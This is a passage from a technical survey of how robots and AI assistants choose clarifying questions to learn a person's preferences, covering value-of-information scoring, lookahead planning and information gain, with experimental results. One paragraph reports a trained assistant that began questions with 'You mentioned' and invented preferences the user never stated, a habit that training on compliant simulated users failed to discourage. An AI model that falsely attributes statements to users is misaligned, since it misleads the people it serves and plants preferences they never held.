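
| Example | Is the person available later? | Best possible return | Return using no-more-questions values | Return using known-after-this-step values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fork | Yes | 4.5 | 4 | **4.5** |
| Fork | No | 4 | **4** | 2.5 |
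| Lunch | Yes | 6.5 | 6 | **6.5** |
| Lunch | No | 6 | **6** | 4.5 |

In both examples, the optimistic values give the best result when the person is available later, and the pessimistic values do when the person isn't. With these numbers, wrongly expecting to learn more lowers the result three times as much as wrongly expecting to learn nothing.

### Waiting for knowledge that never comes

Even when the person is always available, a robot that uses known-after-this-step values can go through a whole task without asking. Suppose it has to choose between two ways of doing something at each of 50 steps, such as driving faster or slower. One way is worse for this person by 0.08 each time, and the robot doesn't know which. Guessing loses an average of 0.04 per step, or 2 over the whole task. Asking which way is worse loses 0.05 once. But at every step the robot assumes it will know the answer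 after that step, so it compares 0.05 with 0.04 and guesses.

The robot should ask immediately, because each step of delay loses another 0.04 and doesn't reduce the penalty for asking. But the known-after-this-step score counts only the benefit to the next action, which is 0.04. This is less than the 0.05 penalty, so the robot guesses. Its belief doesn't change, so it guesses again at every later step and ends up losing 2 to save 0.05. The no-more-questions score is 2 at the start, so a robot that used it would ask.

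The shortfall grows with the discount factor γ. If a preference matters equally at every step, an answer the robot would otherwise never get is worth 1/(1 − γ) times its benefit to the next action, or 5 times at γ = 0.8 and 100 times at γ = 0.99.

A robot that can stand still may get stuck. Suppose the robot at the fork can wait for a step, with γ = 0.99. It values turning now at 5 and waiting at 9.9, because it assumes it will know the correct turn one step later. An answer would raise its value only from 9.9 to 10, so the question's score is 0.1. With a query cost of 1, the robot waits instead of asking, then faces the same choice and waits again. The argument that the errors cancel relies on questions having high scores wherever the policies disagree. Here the policies disagree completely, but the option of waiting makes the score low.

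Lowering the threshold would solve both problems. With a threshold of 0.03 in the 50-step task, or 0.09 at the fork, the robot would ask at once. Because Myers and colleagues chose the threshold by counting questions, they may have corrected for scores that were too low without needing to know why. But a single threshold can't correct every score, because the shortfall differs between questions.

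### When the errors cancel

The remaining error in the known-after-this-step value is the difference between two gains:

K(b) − V(b) = [K(b) − N(b)] − [V(b) − N(b)]

The robot would gain K(b) − N(b) if it learned the reward function after its next action without having to ask. It will gain V(b) − N(b) from its later questions, after subtracting the penalty for asking them. The optimistic and pessimistic errors cancel more fully the closer these two gains are.

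At the start of the fork example, free knowledge would add 2.5. If the person is available later, the robot's ability to ask then adds 2, so K is only 0.5 too high. That 0.5 is the expected cost of the question, which the robot has a 50% chance of needing. If the person isn't available later, the robot can't ask, so the later gain is 0 and K is 2.5 too high.

The two errors therefore offset each other best when the robot can delay asking without harm until the answer matters, the person is still available then, and their answers are reliable and take little effort to get. The robot also has to ask when the time comes, and the previous examples show that it may not.

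A weaker condition is enough for choosing a question well. If K is too high by the same amount with and without the answer, the error cancels when we subtract. For example, the lunch robot may also be unsure how the person wants the table laid. If table laying has nothing to do with cake, this uncertainty inflates both terms equally and doesn't affect the score for "Do you like cake?"

The size of the remaining error can still affect the decision. In the fork example, an error of 0.5 lowers the score from 0.5 to 0, and the robot rightly waits with either score. If asking carried a penalty of 0.4 at the start and 1 at the fork, the robot should ask at the start, but the known-after-this-step score would still be 0.

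### An earlier analysis of "ask now or never"

*Analyzing Myopic Approaches for Multi-Agent Communication* (Becker, Carlin and colleagues, 2009) had already studied the pessimistic assumption in teams of software agents that incur a penalty for communicating. These agents decide whether to exchange information as if they could do so only at the present step, so they communicate whenever the benefit exceeds the penalty, even if waiting would be better.

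Their correction compares communicating now with possibly communicating one step later:

Value of delay = Σ_s′ P(s′) max(0, net value of communicating in s′)

where s′ is the situation at the next step. The agent communicates now only if the net value of doing so is positive and also higher than the value of delay.

This rule handles both versions of the fork example. Asking at the start has a net value of 2.5 − 1 = 1.5. Asking at the fork has a net value of 5 − 1 = 4, and the robot has a 50% chance of getting there, so delay is worth 2. That is more than 1.5, so the robot waits. If the person won't be available at the fork, delay is worth 0 and the robot asks immediately. The rule requires a forecast of whether the person will be available, but not a full plan for every later question.

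In one example from Becker and colleagues, the correction halved the amount of communication without reducing the agents' reward. They also noticed an error that the correction doesn't fix. An agent that plans its actions as if it will never communicate again may avoid situations that are valuable only if it can communicate. The lunch robot makes this mistake when it goes to the café because it expects to have to guess at the bakery. Looking more steps ahead when deciding whether to communicate helps only partly, because the agent still plans its other actions without accounting for future communication.

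Another of their examples concerns information that arrives unasked. Bob is cooking while Alice is out buying ingredients. If he ignores the possibility that she will call him, he should keep calling her in case the shop has run out of something. In practice he doesn't need to, because he knows she would call if there were a problem, so her silence suggests that all is well. A robot is in a similar position if a person is watching and will object when it starts to turn the wrong way. The optimistic assumption is then closer to the truth, as it is when a person steers the robot continuously.

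Carlin and Zilberstein (2009) describe the same pattern in agents that can't fully observe their surroundings. The agents communicate too much because they overlook the option of communicating later and the chance that another agent will do it first.

### What the driving and pushing experiments found

Myers and colleagues compared their method with two simpler ones. In the *random* method, the robot asks a question with a fixed probability at each step. In the *uncertainty* method, it asks when the Q-value of the best action varies a lot across the tasks it considers possible. When the robot has a short list of actions, in both methods it asks the person to compare the two actions with the highest average Q-value.

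In the driving simulation, the car could move left or right, speed up, slow down or do nothing. The tasks differed in the preferred lane, speed, acceleration, following distance and readiness to change lanes. The car's belief covered 100 tasks, while the simulated people came from 487 others, so their preferences didn't exactly match any the car considered. Using Myers and colleagues' method with a threshold of 0.05, the car asked fewer questions on average than with either simpler method and scored significantly higher. Their method still did best when they varied the settings to compare the methods at different numbers of questions.

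They then ran the driving task with 22 people, who answered through a web page. Each person did five drives with each method, in random order and without knowing which method was in use. Participants had stated beforehand which lane and speed they preferred, and which of the two mattered more.

| Average result | EVOI | Uncertainty | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 8.24 | 10.33 | 8.81 |
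| Deviation from preferred speed | 7.94% | 14.7% | 11.3% |
| Share of time in preferred lane | 56% | 51% | 47% |
| Same question at consecutive steps | 0.00 | 8.51 | 1.03 |
| Rating for asking at important points (out of 7) | 5.32 | 4.00 | 4.23 |
| Rating for driving as the person wanted (out of 7) | 5.36 | 4.73 | 4.32 |

The EVOI method kept significantly closer to the preferred speed than both other methods. It asked significantly fewer questions than the uncertainty method, but the difference from the random method wasn't significant. The differences in lane keeping weren't significant either. The speed figures include only people who cared more about speed, and the lane figures only those who cared more about their lane, so each of those comparisons involves fewer than 22 people.

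People also rated the EVOI method significantly higher than the random method on all five survey statements. They rated it significantly higher than the uncertainty method only on the statement about asking at important points.

The uncertainty method was a weak baseline in this study because about four fifths of its questions repeated the one it had just asked. The study is good evidence for counting an answer's effect on the decision, but a version of the uncertainty method that avoided repeats might have narrowed the gap.

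In the block-pushing simulation, a robot arm had to push a block to a place only a simulated person knew. With a threshold of 0.03, the EVOI method asked significantly fewer questions than the other methods and scored significantly higher. Myers and colleagues also transferred the policies to a real Fetch robot, which pushed a cup to the chosen place. A simulated expert still answered the questions, and the successful transfers were from starting positions where the method had already worked in simulation.

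When the pushing robot didn't ask, it used another approximation, averaging the actions recommended for the different tasks. If the recommended push is to the left for half of the tasks and to the right for the other half, the average may be a push straight ahead, which suits none of them. More accurate values wouldn't remove this error, because it comes from averaging the actions.

Further tests used small grid worlds, where an agent had to find an unknown goal among walls and lava. The EVOI method generally did better than the others. In all three grids, the agent began to score above 0.5 only when the threshold fell below about 0.0012, and it then asked between 5 and 10 questions. Such a low threshold is consistent with scoring questions only by their effect on the next action, because the agent could turn on the spot and, with a discount factor of 0.99, one wasted step reduced the value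 of reaching the goal by only 1%. The tests didn't establish that this was the reason.

The uncertainty method did worse than random questions in the grids. Myers and colleagues think this was partly because the agent could reach a state where it needed to ask but never would. A robot that uses EVOI with too high a threshold could get stuck in the same way.

### What remains untested

None of these experiments isolates the optimistic or the pessimistic error. All the robots acted on averaged Q-values, and none scored its questions with values that assume no more questions or planned several questions ahead. The results show that the complete method works in these settings, perhaps because the errors cancelled, because they were small, or because the choice of threshold compensated for them.

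The settings also made it easier for the two errors to cancel, because someone was always available and answered immediately. The driving experiments used a discount factor of 0.8, so a reward ten steps ahead counted for only 11% of its full value. Mistakes about the distant future could therefore have little effect on the scores. In a harder test, the person would sometimes be unavailable when their preferences matter, or would answer after a delay.

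Myers and colleagues left the "competing effects" of the two errors to future theoretical work, and no such analysis seems to have appeared since.

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) provides newer evidence on how much an agent can lose by waiting to ask. It reports more than 6,000 runs of AI agents on long tasks whose instructions left something out. The runs covered 84 variants of tasks from three benchmarks and used four frontier models. The experimenters supplied the missing information at a chosen point in each run, so they could measure its value at that point separately from the agent's skill at asking.

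Information about the goal lost nearly all its value after the first 10% of the work. The share of tasks that an agent solved in at least one of three attempts fell from 78% to the same level as with no clarification. Information about the task's inputs kept its value until about halfway through. On tasks like these, a selector that waits until an answer would clearly change the next action may ask about the goal too late, because many small steps in the wrong direction can make the answer much less useful.

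Clarification of any type that arrived after the midpoint made the agents do worse than if they had never asked. A free, correct answer can't hurt an ideal planner, because the planner can always carry on as before. The lower bound N(b) ≤ V(b) relies on this, so it may not hold for an agent that handles late information badly. For such an agent, the no-more-questions value can be too high as well as too low.

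## Planning several questions ahead

One-step selection values every answer as if the conversation would end there. *Lookahead* instead values a question by simulating what the system could ask or do after each possible answer. It would remove errors in both directions if it simulated the rest of the conversation with a correct model. That takes too much computation for all but the smallest problems, so every practical method simplifies something and reintroduces some of the error.

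### The Bellman equation for questions

At every turn, the system can either take a final decision a or ask a question q and continue from the updated belief. Let V(b) be the expected reward of the best plan from belief b, after subtracting the cost of its questions. Then

V(b) = max{ max_a E[U(a)], max_q [ −c(q) + γ Σ_r P(r | q) V(b_r) ] }

where c(q) is the query cost, b_r is the belief after answer r, and γ is the discount factor, which is 1 if delay doesn't matter. This is a Bellman equation, which defines the value of a situation through the values of the situations that can follow it. Boutilier set it out for preference elicitation.

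V appears on both sides, so a program needs somewhere to start. Aronsson and colleagues describe a version for systems that choose which facts to look up before making a prediction. It forces the system to stop after k more steps:

V_0(b) = max_a E[U(a)]

V_k(b) = max{ V_0(b), max_q [ −c(q) + γ Σ_r P(r | q) V_(k−1)(b_r) ] }

With k = 1, this is the one-step rule. A longer plan can always stop early, so raising k never lowers the value, and V_k approaches V from below.

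The equation corrects scores that are too low by allowing the system to ask again after an answer. In the three-plan example with 60% reliability and a query cost of 0.05, V_1 is 7 because one answer can't change the decision. With k = 2, asking again after the answer "A" is worth 7.33, more than the 7 from stopping. This raises V_2 to 7.12, so the system asks.

Planning ahead corrects scores that are too high by comparing each question with the best alternative, which may be another question. One example is the earlier choice between a careful answer, which is perfectly reliable and costs 2, and quick answers, which are 80% reliable, have independent mistakes and cost 0.1 each.

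| Questions the plan may use | Value of asking for the careful answer first | Value of asking for a quick answer first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | **8.00** | 7.90 |
| 2 | 8.00 | **8.44** |
| 3 | 8.00 | **8.76** |
| No limit | 8.00 | **9.36** |

The one-step rule picks the careful answer, which loses 0.44 compared with a plan of two quick questions.

The equation covers only the events the designer includes. If the person will fill in a form tomorrow, or the robot will learn from experience, the model needs to include those observations and an option to wait for them. Otherwise, a planner can overestimate the value of asking a question today, however many steps ahead it plans.

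### Looking two steps ahead

The simplest extension is to look two questions ahead (k = 2). For every first question and every possible answer to it, the program repeats the one-step selection. Eight options give 28 pairs to compare, and two possible answers to each comparison give 56 hypothetical beliefs. The program must score 28 questions under each belief, which makes 1,568 scores instead of 28. Scoring every pair once took more than a day for the film database that Vendrov and colleagues used, so exhaustive two-step lookahead would take more than 2.8 million days.

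A program can reduce the computation needed to plan ahead by trying only some of the candidates for the first question. It shouldn't choose these candidates by their one-step scores alone, because questions that are useful together can each score zero on their own and would be left out.

Two-step lookahead still assumes that the conversation ends after the second answer. In the example with quick answers, it computes a value of 8.44, while the best plan is worth 9.36. The system does much better than its own estimate because it plans again after every answer and often finds that two more questions are worthwhile. It asks about 3.7 questions and achieves a value of 9.29 on average.

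That works only if the system starts asking. Looking two questions ahead is enough to make it start in Boutilier's seven-outcome example, where a pair of questions is worth 0.10 and the penalty for asking them is at most 0.04, but not in the three-plan example at 55% reliability, where it takes three answers to change the decision.

### Scoring whole sets of questions

The program can also look further ahead by evaluating a fixed set of questions S, assuming it will hear all the answers before deciding. It compares their joint value, EVOI(S), with the total query cost. Each calculation is simpler because the program doesn't have to choose a follow-up for each answer.

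The method does not account for the benefit of stopping early. In the three-plan example at 60% reliability, with a penalty of 0.11 per question, two questions seem not worth asking when evaluated as a fixed pair. They are worth asking if the system skips the second question when the first answer is "B".

There are also too many sets to check, since 20 questions have about a million subsets. Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton (2013), in *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information*, a paper from 1991 on medical diagnosis, check only a few of them:

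1. Compute the value of each test on its own, minus its cost. If any result is positive, perform the test with the highest one.
2. Otherwise, rank the tests by this net value.
3. Compute the net value of the first two tests together, then the first three, and so on.
4. If any of these sets has a positive net value, perform the first test in the ranking. Then repeat the whole procedure with the updated belief.

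This takes at most n sets for n tests, but a set of m yes-or-no tests still has 2^m combinations of results. Heckerman and colleagues avoid listing them when there are two hypotheses and two decisions. Suppose a test comes out positive with probability y₁ if hypothesis H is true and y₀ if it is false. A positive result then adds ln(y₁/y₀) to the logarithm of the odds of H, and a negative result adds ln((1 − y₁)/(1 − y₀)). These amounts are called weights of evidence. If H is true, one test's weight has

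mean = y₁ ln(y₁/y₀) + (1 − y₁) ln((1 − y₁)/(1 − y₀))

variance = y₁(1 − y₁) × [ln(y₁(1 − y₀) / (y₀(1 − y₁)))]²

If the tests are independent given the hypothesis, the means and variances add up. By the central limit theorem, the total weight is roughly normal when there are many tests. The best decision changes when the total exceeds

W* = ln(p*/(1 − p*)) − ln(P(H)/(1 − P(H)))

where p* is the probability of H at which the two decisions are equally good. The program looks up the chance of exceeding W* under each hypothesis in a table of the normal distribution, and from these two chances it gets the value of the whole set.

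We can check the approximation by dropping plan B from the three-plan example, so that the system chooses only between A and the compromise C. H is the hypothesis that the person wants A, p* is 0.7, and each answer is 60% reliable.

| Answers | Exact value | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

It is accurate for 20 answers but gives a worthless single answer a positive value, so a program should compute small sets exactly.

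The restriction to two hypotheses and two decisions is severe for preference elicitation, where there may be thousands of reward functions and options. Heckerman and colleagues suggest merging the possibilities into two groups, such as benign and malignant diseases. They acknowledge that merging discards details of the preferences and makes the tests depend on each other, but they show how to handle some forms of dependence, such as when tests depend on each other only within separate groups.

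The ranking can also cause the program to miss a useful combination. Two complementary questions with low individual scores may be far apart in the list, so the program evaluates them together only as part of a large set with a high total cost. Whenever some question looks worthwhile on its own, the method behaves exactly like one-step selection, so it doesn't correct scores that are too high. In the earlier example, it would ask for the careful answer at a cost of 2.

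### Treating a plan as one large question

In *Characterizing EVOI-Sufficient k-Response Query Sets in Decision Problems*, Cohn, Singh and Durfee (2014) found a way to plan n questions without searching through sequences of questions. They assume that people answer correctly and that the system may ask any question with k possible answers.

A plan of n questions, each with k possible answers, has k^n possible series of answers, so it can't be worth more than the best single question with k^n answers. By the equivalence between questions and shortlists, that question amounts to a shortlist of k^n decisions. The system can find the person's favourite on the shortlist in n questions by dividing the list into k groups, asking which group contains the favourite, and repeating this with the chosen group. The planning problem is therefore equivalent to choosing a good shortlist.

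A selector needs to ask questions about groups. If it only compares individual options, it may lose value even if it plans perfectly. Suppose there are two hotels and two campsites, and the person might rank them in any order. Asking "Hotel or campsite?" and then comparing the two places of the chosen kind always finds the favourite. Two comparisons between individual places can't guarantee this, because they rule out at most two of the four.

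With 100 possible decisions and three yes-or-no questions, the shortlist has eight items. There are about 186 billion such shortlists, but the greedy method from earlier considers fewer than 800 additions. Cohn and colleagues apply the method's 63% guarantee to these shortlists, but the theorem behind that guarantee still covers only a shortlist's total value.

The method assumes a fixed number of questions, doesn't assess whether each one is worth asking, and doesn't account for mistakes. People may also find questions about groups hard to answer. Cohn and colleagues recognise that the groups would have to match categories people already understand. "Hotel or campsite?" meets that requirement, unlike a question about a computer-generated group of 16 unrelated products.

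### Computing the plan in advance

Boutilier's program does the computation before the conversation starts. For each type of question, it learns a function that takes the current belief and the probability named in the standard gamble, and estimates the value of asking the question. To train these functions, the program repeatedly samples a belief and a question, computes the right-hand side of the Bellman equation from its current estimates, and adjusts that question type's function towards the result. It computes the values of final decisions exactly.

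In a problem with four outcomes and six decisions, the first 64,000 updates took only 83 seconds because each covered just one answer followed by a final decision. The next 160,000 used the learned estimates and took 3.3 hours on a 933 MHz computer. Most of that time was spent finding the best probability for each standard gamble. With 20 outcomes and 30 decisions, each full update took 0.57 seconds, so 240,000 of them took about 38 hours. After training, choosing a question took a few hundredths of a second.

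The learned values were too rough for reliable questioning. Boutilier reports that the system often got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions. Rough values probably also explain the unnecessary questions in the seven-outcome example. The two sides of the equation differed there by about 0.025 on average, which can make a useless question look worthwhile when the penalty for asking is only 0.02. The winner's curse also favours asking over stopping, because the values of questions are rough estimates and the value of deciding is exact.

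Doshi and Roy (2008), in *The Permutable POMDP*, made advance planning easier by assuming that the options are interchangeable. If a media player assigns a 60% probability to the person wanting a CD and 40% to their wanting television, it should take the same kind of action as it would with the probabilities reversed, such as asking for confirmation. The program can therefore sort the probabilities in each belief from highest to lowest and plan only for the sorted version. For a wheelchair with ten possible destinations, one plan covers up to 3.6 million orderings of each belief.

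The shortcut adds no error if every correct choice is equally good, every wrong one is equally bad, and every request is equally easy to recognise. It doesn't fit the three-plan example, because the compromise C has a different role from A and B. Doshi and Roy argue that the symmetric model may still be a reasonable approximation when small differences between options don't change the best plan much.

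### Tree search

Monte Carlo tree search does its planning during the conversation and concentrates on the sequences that look most promising. It is best known from programs that play Go. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Construction*, applied it to comparisons between options described by several criteria. Before each question, their program runs 300 simulations with four steps:

1. Starting from the present belief, follow the most promising questions already in the tree.
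2. Add a question that the program hasn't yet tried at that point.
3. Fill the rest of the conversation with random questions, and draw answers to all of them from the belief.
4. Record how much these answers reduce the variance of the belief, and update the average result of every question on the path.

It then asks the first question with the highest average. The program assumes a known limit on the number of questions and applies no penalty for asking them. Its score also differs from EVOI because it rewards learning about the person whether or not the answer affects a decision.

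The random questions in the third step leave a bias against any question that is useful only with the right follow-up. Its value comes out too low because the simulation will probably ask something else. More simulations would help, since the tree would then contain the good follow-ups, but 300 simulations give each of 28 possible first questions only about 11 on average. The published algorithm's tree also branches on questions and not on answers, so it can't prepare a different follow-up for each reply, although the system plans again after every real reply.

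The search may hardly concentrate on promising questions. It chooses a path by adding a bonus to each question's average result. With the usual setting, the bonus is 2√(ln N / n) for a question tried in n of N simulations, or about 1.4 for one tried in 11 of 300. The variance of the belief in this study starts at no more than 1/6, so unless the program rescales the results, the bonus will outweigh any difference between questions.

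Wang and colleagues tested the method on simulated people, with 6 to 10 options and 2 to 5 criteria. They created 20 problems of each size and measured the remaining uncertainty after 2, 4, 6 and 8 questions, which gave 640 comparisons. The other methods included one-step and two-step versions of two rules. One rule reduces uncertainty about which option in each pair is better, and the other reduces uncertainty about the options' ranks.

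| Number of comparisons (out of 640) in which | Variance of the belief | Uncertainty about pairs | Uncertainty about ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search beat the one-step pair rule | 466 | 408 | 414 |
| Tree search beat the two-step pair rule | 465 | 419 | 406 |
| Tree search beat random questions | 588 | 524 | 518 |
| The two-step pair rule beat its one-step version | 312 | 290 | 307 |
| The two-step rank rule beat its one-step version | 345 | 345 | 351 |

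Tree search won significantly more often than every other method on all three measures, and its lead generally grew with the number of questions. But it was also the only method that aimed to reduce the variance of the belief. The study didn't include a one-step rule with the same aim, so we can't tell how much of the lead came from planning ahead and how much came from targeting variance.

The two-step rules are a cleaner test because they differ from their one-step versions only in how far they look ahead. In this comparison, planning didn't reliably help. The two-step pair rule did significantly worse than the one-step rule on the measures of uncertainty about pairs and about ranks, and the two-step rank rule's small lead wasn't significant on any measure. None of the three measures shows whether the system would have made better decisions.

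### Training a policy on simulated conversations

A system can also learn a *questioning policy*, a rule that chooses the next question directly from the conversation so far. During training, the system samples a simulated person, uses the policy to choose which questions to ask them, and scores the final decision, minus a penalty for the questions asked. It then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring conversations more likely. Aronsson and colleagues call such methods model-free because they don't predict the answer to each possible question when choosing one. The same approach can choose a sequence of medical tests or experiments.

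The reward comes at the end, so training can in principle teach the policy to ask a question whose benefit appears only later. After training, choosing a question takes very little computation. The drawbacks are that the policy may not have learned the best sequence and that it depends on real people behaving like the simulated ones.

*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared trained language models with a simple belief model. The assistant could ask a new user five questions to find out how they wanted a problem explained, for example with how much detail or in what tone. The problems came from medicine, mathematics, social reasoning and common sense, and language models simulated the users. Each user cared about only two to four preferences.

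One assistant was Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from 2024, which Bose and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning on the quality of the final explanation. Another was CollabLLM, a version of the same model trained on the outcomes of whole conversations to collaborate better in general. The belief model was a set of linear regressions with about 12,000 parameters. It learned from other users' complete profiles how preferences correlate, and it chose its questions one step at a time. The scores below run from 0 for an explanation that ignores preferences to 100 for one based on the user's full profile.

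| Method | Medicine | Mathematics | Social reasoning | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average user's preferences, no questions | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 |
| CollabLLM | 20.3 | 26.4 | 24.8 | 20.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 |
| Belief model, one-step choice | **77.4** | **80.1** | **87.3** | **78.2** |

In three of the four areas, the model trained by reinforcement learning did worse than assuming everyone has average preferences. It had learned a nearly fixed list of questions. When two users gave different answers to the same question, its next question differed at most 28% of the time, and never in mathematics. The belief model's next question differed 39% to 62% of the time.

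Bose and colleagues blame the training signal. Five questions from a list of 20 can be asked in more than a million different sequences, and each conversation yields a single score that doesn't show which questions helped. The belief model instead learned from a separate label for every preference. CollabLLM had no preference labels in training and asked general questions, such as ones about the user's background.

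The experiment shows that training on final outcomes doesn't ensure good planning, but it doesn't rule out that planning is useful, because the trained model had to learn what users tend to want as well as what to ask. Bose and colleagues propose a fairer test that keeps the belief model fixed and trains only the choice of questions, with a reward after every answer.

### How much one-step choice loses

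The same study compared five ways of choosing questions with the belief model. Two picked the question with the highest one-step score, each using a different score, and two picked at random but favoured questions with high scores. The fifth picked completely at random. The four methods that used scores differed by at most 0.04 on a scale from 1 to 5, which is within the variation between repeated trials. Completely random choice came within 0.01 of the best method in every area.

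Bose and colleagues conclude that one-step choice loses little in this setting. They argue that an answer about one preference also improves the predictions about all the others, so even a one-step rule takes some account of the future. They expect the gap between one-step choice and planning to widen under three conditions:

- The system can ask far fewer questions than there are preferences to learn.
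- A few preferences matter much more than the rest.
- The belief model is weaker, so each answer reveals less about the other preferences.

Planning ahead can improve on one-step choice only when the system has more than one question left but can't freely ask them all. With one question left, one-step choice is exactly right, and if the system can freely ask everything, the order doesn't matter.

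The evidence for the study's conclusion is indirect, because none of the five methods planned ahead. One-step choice could also tie with random choice if the useful questions were complementary and every one-step rule missed them. More likely, the belief model could predict most preferences from any few answers. Even so, the best results were 13 to 23 points below those for a full profile, and the study doesn't show how much of that gap better questions could close.

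Older evidence suggests that one-step choice can be good enough. Heckerman and colleagues cite a 1968 study by Anthony Gorry in which choosing tests this way didn't significantly reduce the accuracy of a program for diagnosing congenital heart disease. That program had many informative tests to choose from, so a single result could often change the diagnosis.

### Why deeper planning can do worse

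With a correct model and exact computation, looking further ahead never lowers the value of the best plan. Real planners have neither, and their errors can affect the choice at each additional step.

If every application of the Bellman equation adds an error of up to ε, the estimate for a plan of k questions can be wrong by up to k × ε when γ is 1. The winner's curse applies at every step, so the errors don't simply average out. The number of plans grows quickly too. With 28 pairs and no repeated questions, there are 28 first questions but 20,412 two-question plans, because the system can choose a different second question after each answer. This may partly explain why two-step lookahead did no better in the tests by Wang and colleagues, who estimated the values by sampling.

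Errors in the response model build up in a similar way. Suppose that for each type of person, the assumed probabilities of the answers to any question are off by at most δ. The predicted probabilities for a series of k answers can then be off by up to k × δ, and the plan's expected reward, before query costs, can be off by up to k × δ times the range of possible rewards.

Assuming that mistakes are independent is especially risky. In the three-plan example with 60% reliability, suppose the person gives the same answer every time the system asks "A or B?", because any misunderstanding persists. The system would still count each repetition as new evidence. The table ignores query costs.

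| Answers the system plans to hear | Reward it expects | Reward it gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| 2 | 7.20 | 6.96 |
| 3 | 7.21 | 6.96 |
| 4 | 7.40 | 6.00 |

The one-step system doesn't act on the answer and keeps the compromise. After four identical answers, the deeper planner always chooses the plan the person named, which is wrong 40% of the time. The deeper planner's expected reward rises with every row even as the actual reward falls or stays the same, so its own estimates don't show the problem.

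Training on simulated people can go wrong in the same way. In a variant of their experiment, Bose and colleagues let the simulated user give fuller, more cooperative answers. The trained assistant began its questions with "You mentioned" and attributed to the user preferences they had never stated. The simulated user went along with this, so training didn't discourage the habit. A real user might object, or might accept the suggestion and leave the assistant with a preference it had invented.

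A designer can limit these errors by planning only two or three questions ahead, replanning after every real answer, and testing the plan on simulated people whose mistakes differ from those in the response model. If planning ahead loses its advantage when mistakes persist or answers are a few percentage points less reliable, the one-step rule is safer.

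## Scoring questions by what they teach

A question can have a one-step value of zero because its answer is useless or because the answer isn't useful yet. Planning ahead distinguishes these cases by simulating later questions. A simpler remedy is to keep choosing one question at a time but score each by how much its answer would teach the system, whether or not it would change the decision.

The usual score of this kind is information gain, the expected reduction in entropy. A belief that gives probability p_i to each possibility i has an entropy of −Σ p_i log₂ p_i bits. Entropy is 1 bit for two equally likely possibilities, 2 bits for four, and 0 bits for certainty.

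In Boutilier's seven-outcome example, the person's type has an entropy of log₂ 6 = 2.585 bits. "Do you like outcome 1?" has an EVOI of 0. But a yes, which has a probability of 1/3, leaves two types and 1 bit of entropy, and a no leaves four types and 2 bits. The information gain about the type is therefore

2.585 − (1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 2) = 0.92 bits

A system that maximises this score asks the question, then keeps choosing questions that split the remaining types in half. Without looking ahead, it identifies the type in 2.67 questions on average, the fewest possible.

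### Volume removal and information gain

An older score, *volume removal*, treats the belief as a volume of possible reward functions and measures how much of it an answer is expected to remove. It depends only on how likely each answer is:

Volume removal = 1 − Σ_r P(r | q)²

With two answers, the score reaches its maximum of 0.5 when both are equally likely. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) proved that a question with identical options always achieves this maximum. The system can't predict which option the person will pick, but only because the person has no reason to prefer either. The method had worked in practice because programs searching for the highest-scoring question usually stopped at a different one that scored higher than similar questions.

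A question can be too hard to answer even when its options differ. Suppose a robot is learning how fast to reach for a plate, and any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be right. Volume removal would have it ask the person to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second, which look the same.

Information gain avoids this by subtracting the part of the uncertainty that comes from the person:

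Information gain = H(r | q) − Σ_R P(R) H(r | q, R)

Here H is entropy. The first term is the system's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain given the person's reward function, so it is large when the person finds the question hard. The best questions have answers that the system can't predict but the person can give confidently.

The three-plan example shows the difference, using the logistic response model with β at 0.14.

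| Question | EVOI | Volume removal | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A or B?" | **1.0** | 0.493 | **0.268** |
| "A or C?" | 0.32 | 0.498 | 0.077 |
| "B or C?" | 0.19 | 0.482 | 0.078 |
| "A or A?" | 0 | **0.500** | 0 |

Volume removal ranks the meaningless question first. Information gain identifies the same best question as EVOI, but it rates "A or C?" and "B or C?" almost equally, although the first is worth much more to the system.

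In simulations of four robot tasks, Bıyık and colleagues found that robots learned reward functions faster from questions chosen by information gain than from those chosen by volume removal. They also tested both methods with 15 people on two simulated tasks and 12 people on a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method without knowing which was which. Participants rated the information-gain questions significantly easier in all three tasks, and in the two simulated tasks they preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions.

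### Learning things that don't matter

Scoring questions by information gain can give credit for answers that will never be useful, which is a different error from the one EVOI can make by giving no credit for answers that would be useful later.

In the seven-outcome example, the reward of outcome 7 is somewhere between 0.7 and 0.8. The answer to "Is outcome 7 worth more than 0.75 to you?" gives exactly 1 bit of information about the reward function, more than the 0.92 bits from "Do you like outcome 1?" But once the system knows the person's type, it will choose a gamble worth at least 0.9, whatever the exact reward of outcome 7. The system could also keep halving the range, and every error-free answer would give another bit.

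*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot collecting food for someone whose tastes it doesn't know. The robot can move only four steps, and two routes might be best. Both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so to choose between them the robot only needs to ask about the apple and the corn. A robot trying to learn the whole reward function would ask about all four.

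This waste can make information gain worse than random choice. In one of their tests, a simulated swimming robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal, learning what to do from ratings of short clips. They measured *regret*, the shortfall in reward compared with the best behaviour. After 20 questions, average regret was 13.3 with information gain and 11.8 with random questions. Information gain spread questions over the whole corridor, including parts that mattered little for improving the robot's behaviour.

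*A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) describes two more causes of waste. Different parameters can produce the same behaviour, so distinguishing them is useless. Also, a parameter that affects only a few situations contributes as much entropy as one that affects nearly all of them. The problem gets worse if the system asks its questions in one setting and uses the answers in another, because the score does not account for where the system will use the reward function.

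### Uncertainty about the best action

One way to reduce this waste is to measure information about the best decision instead of the whole reward function. With this measure, the question about outcome 1 in the seven-outcome example still scores 0.92 bits, and the question about outcome 7 scores 0.

*Active Sampling*, which Lopes, Melo and Montesano introduced in 2009, applies this idea to tasks with many states. The system asks which action the person would take in some state s, and it chooses the state where it is least certain of the answer. If there is always a single best action, the score is

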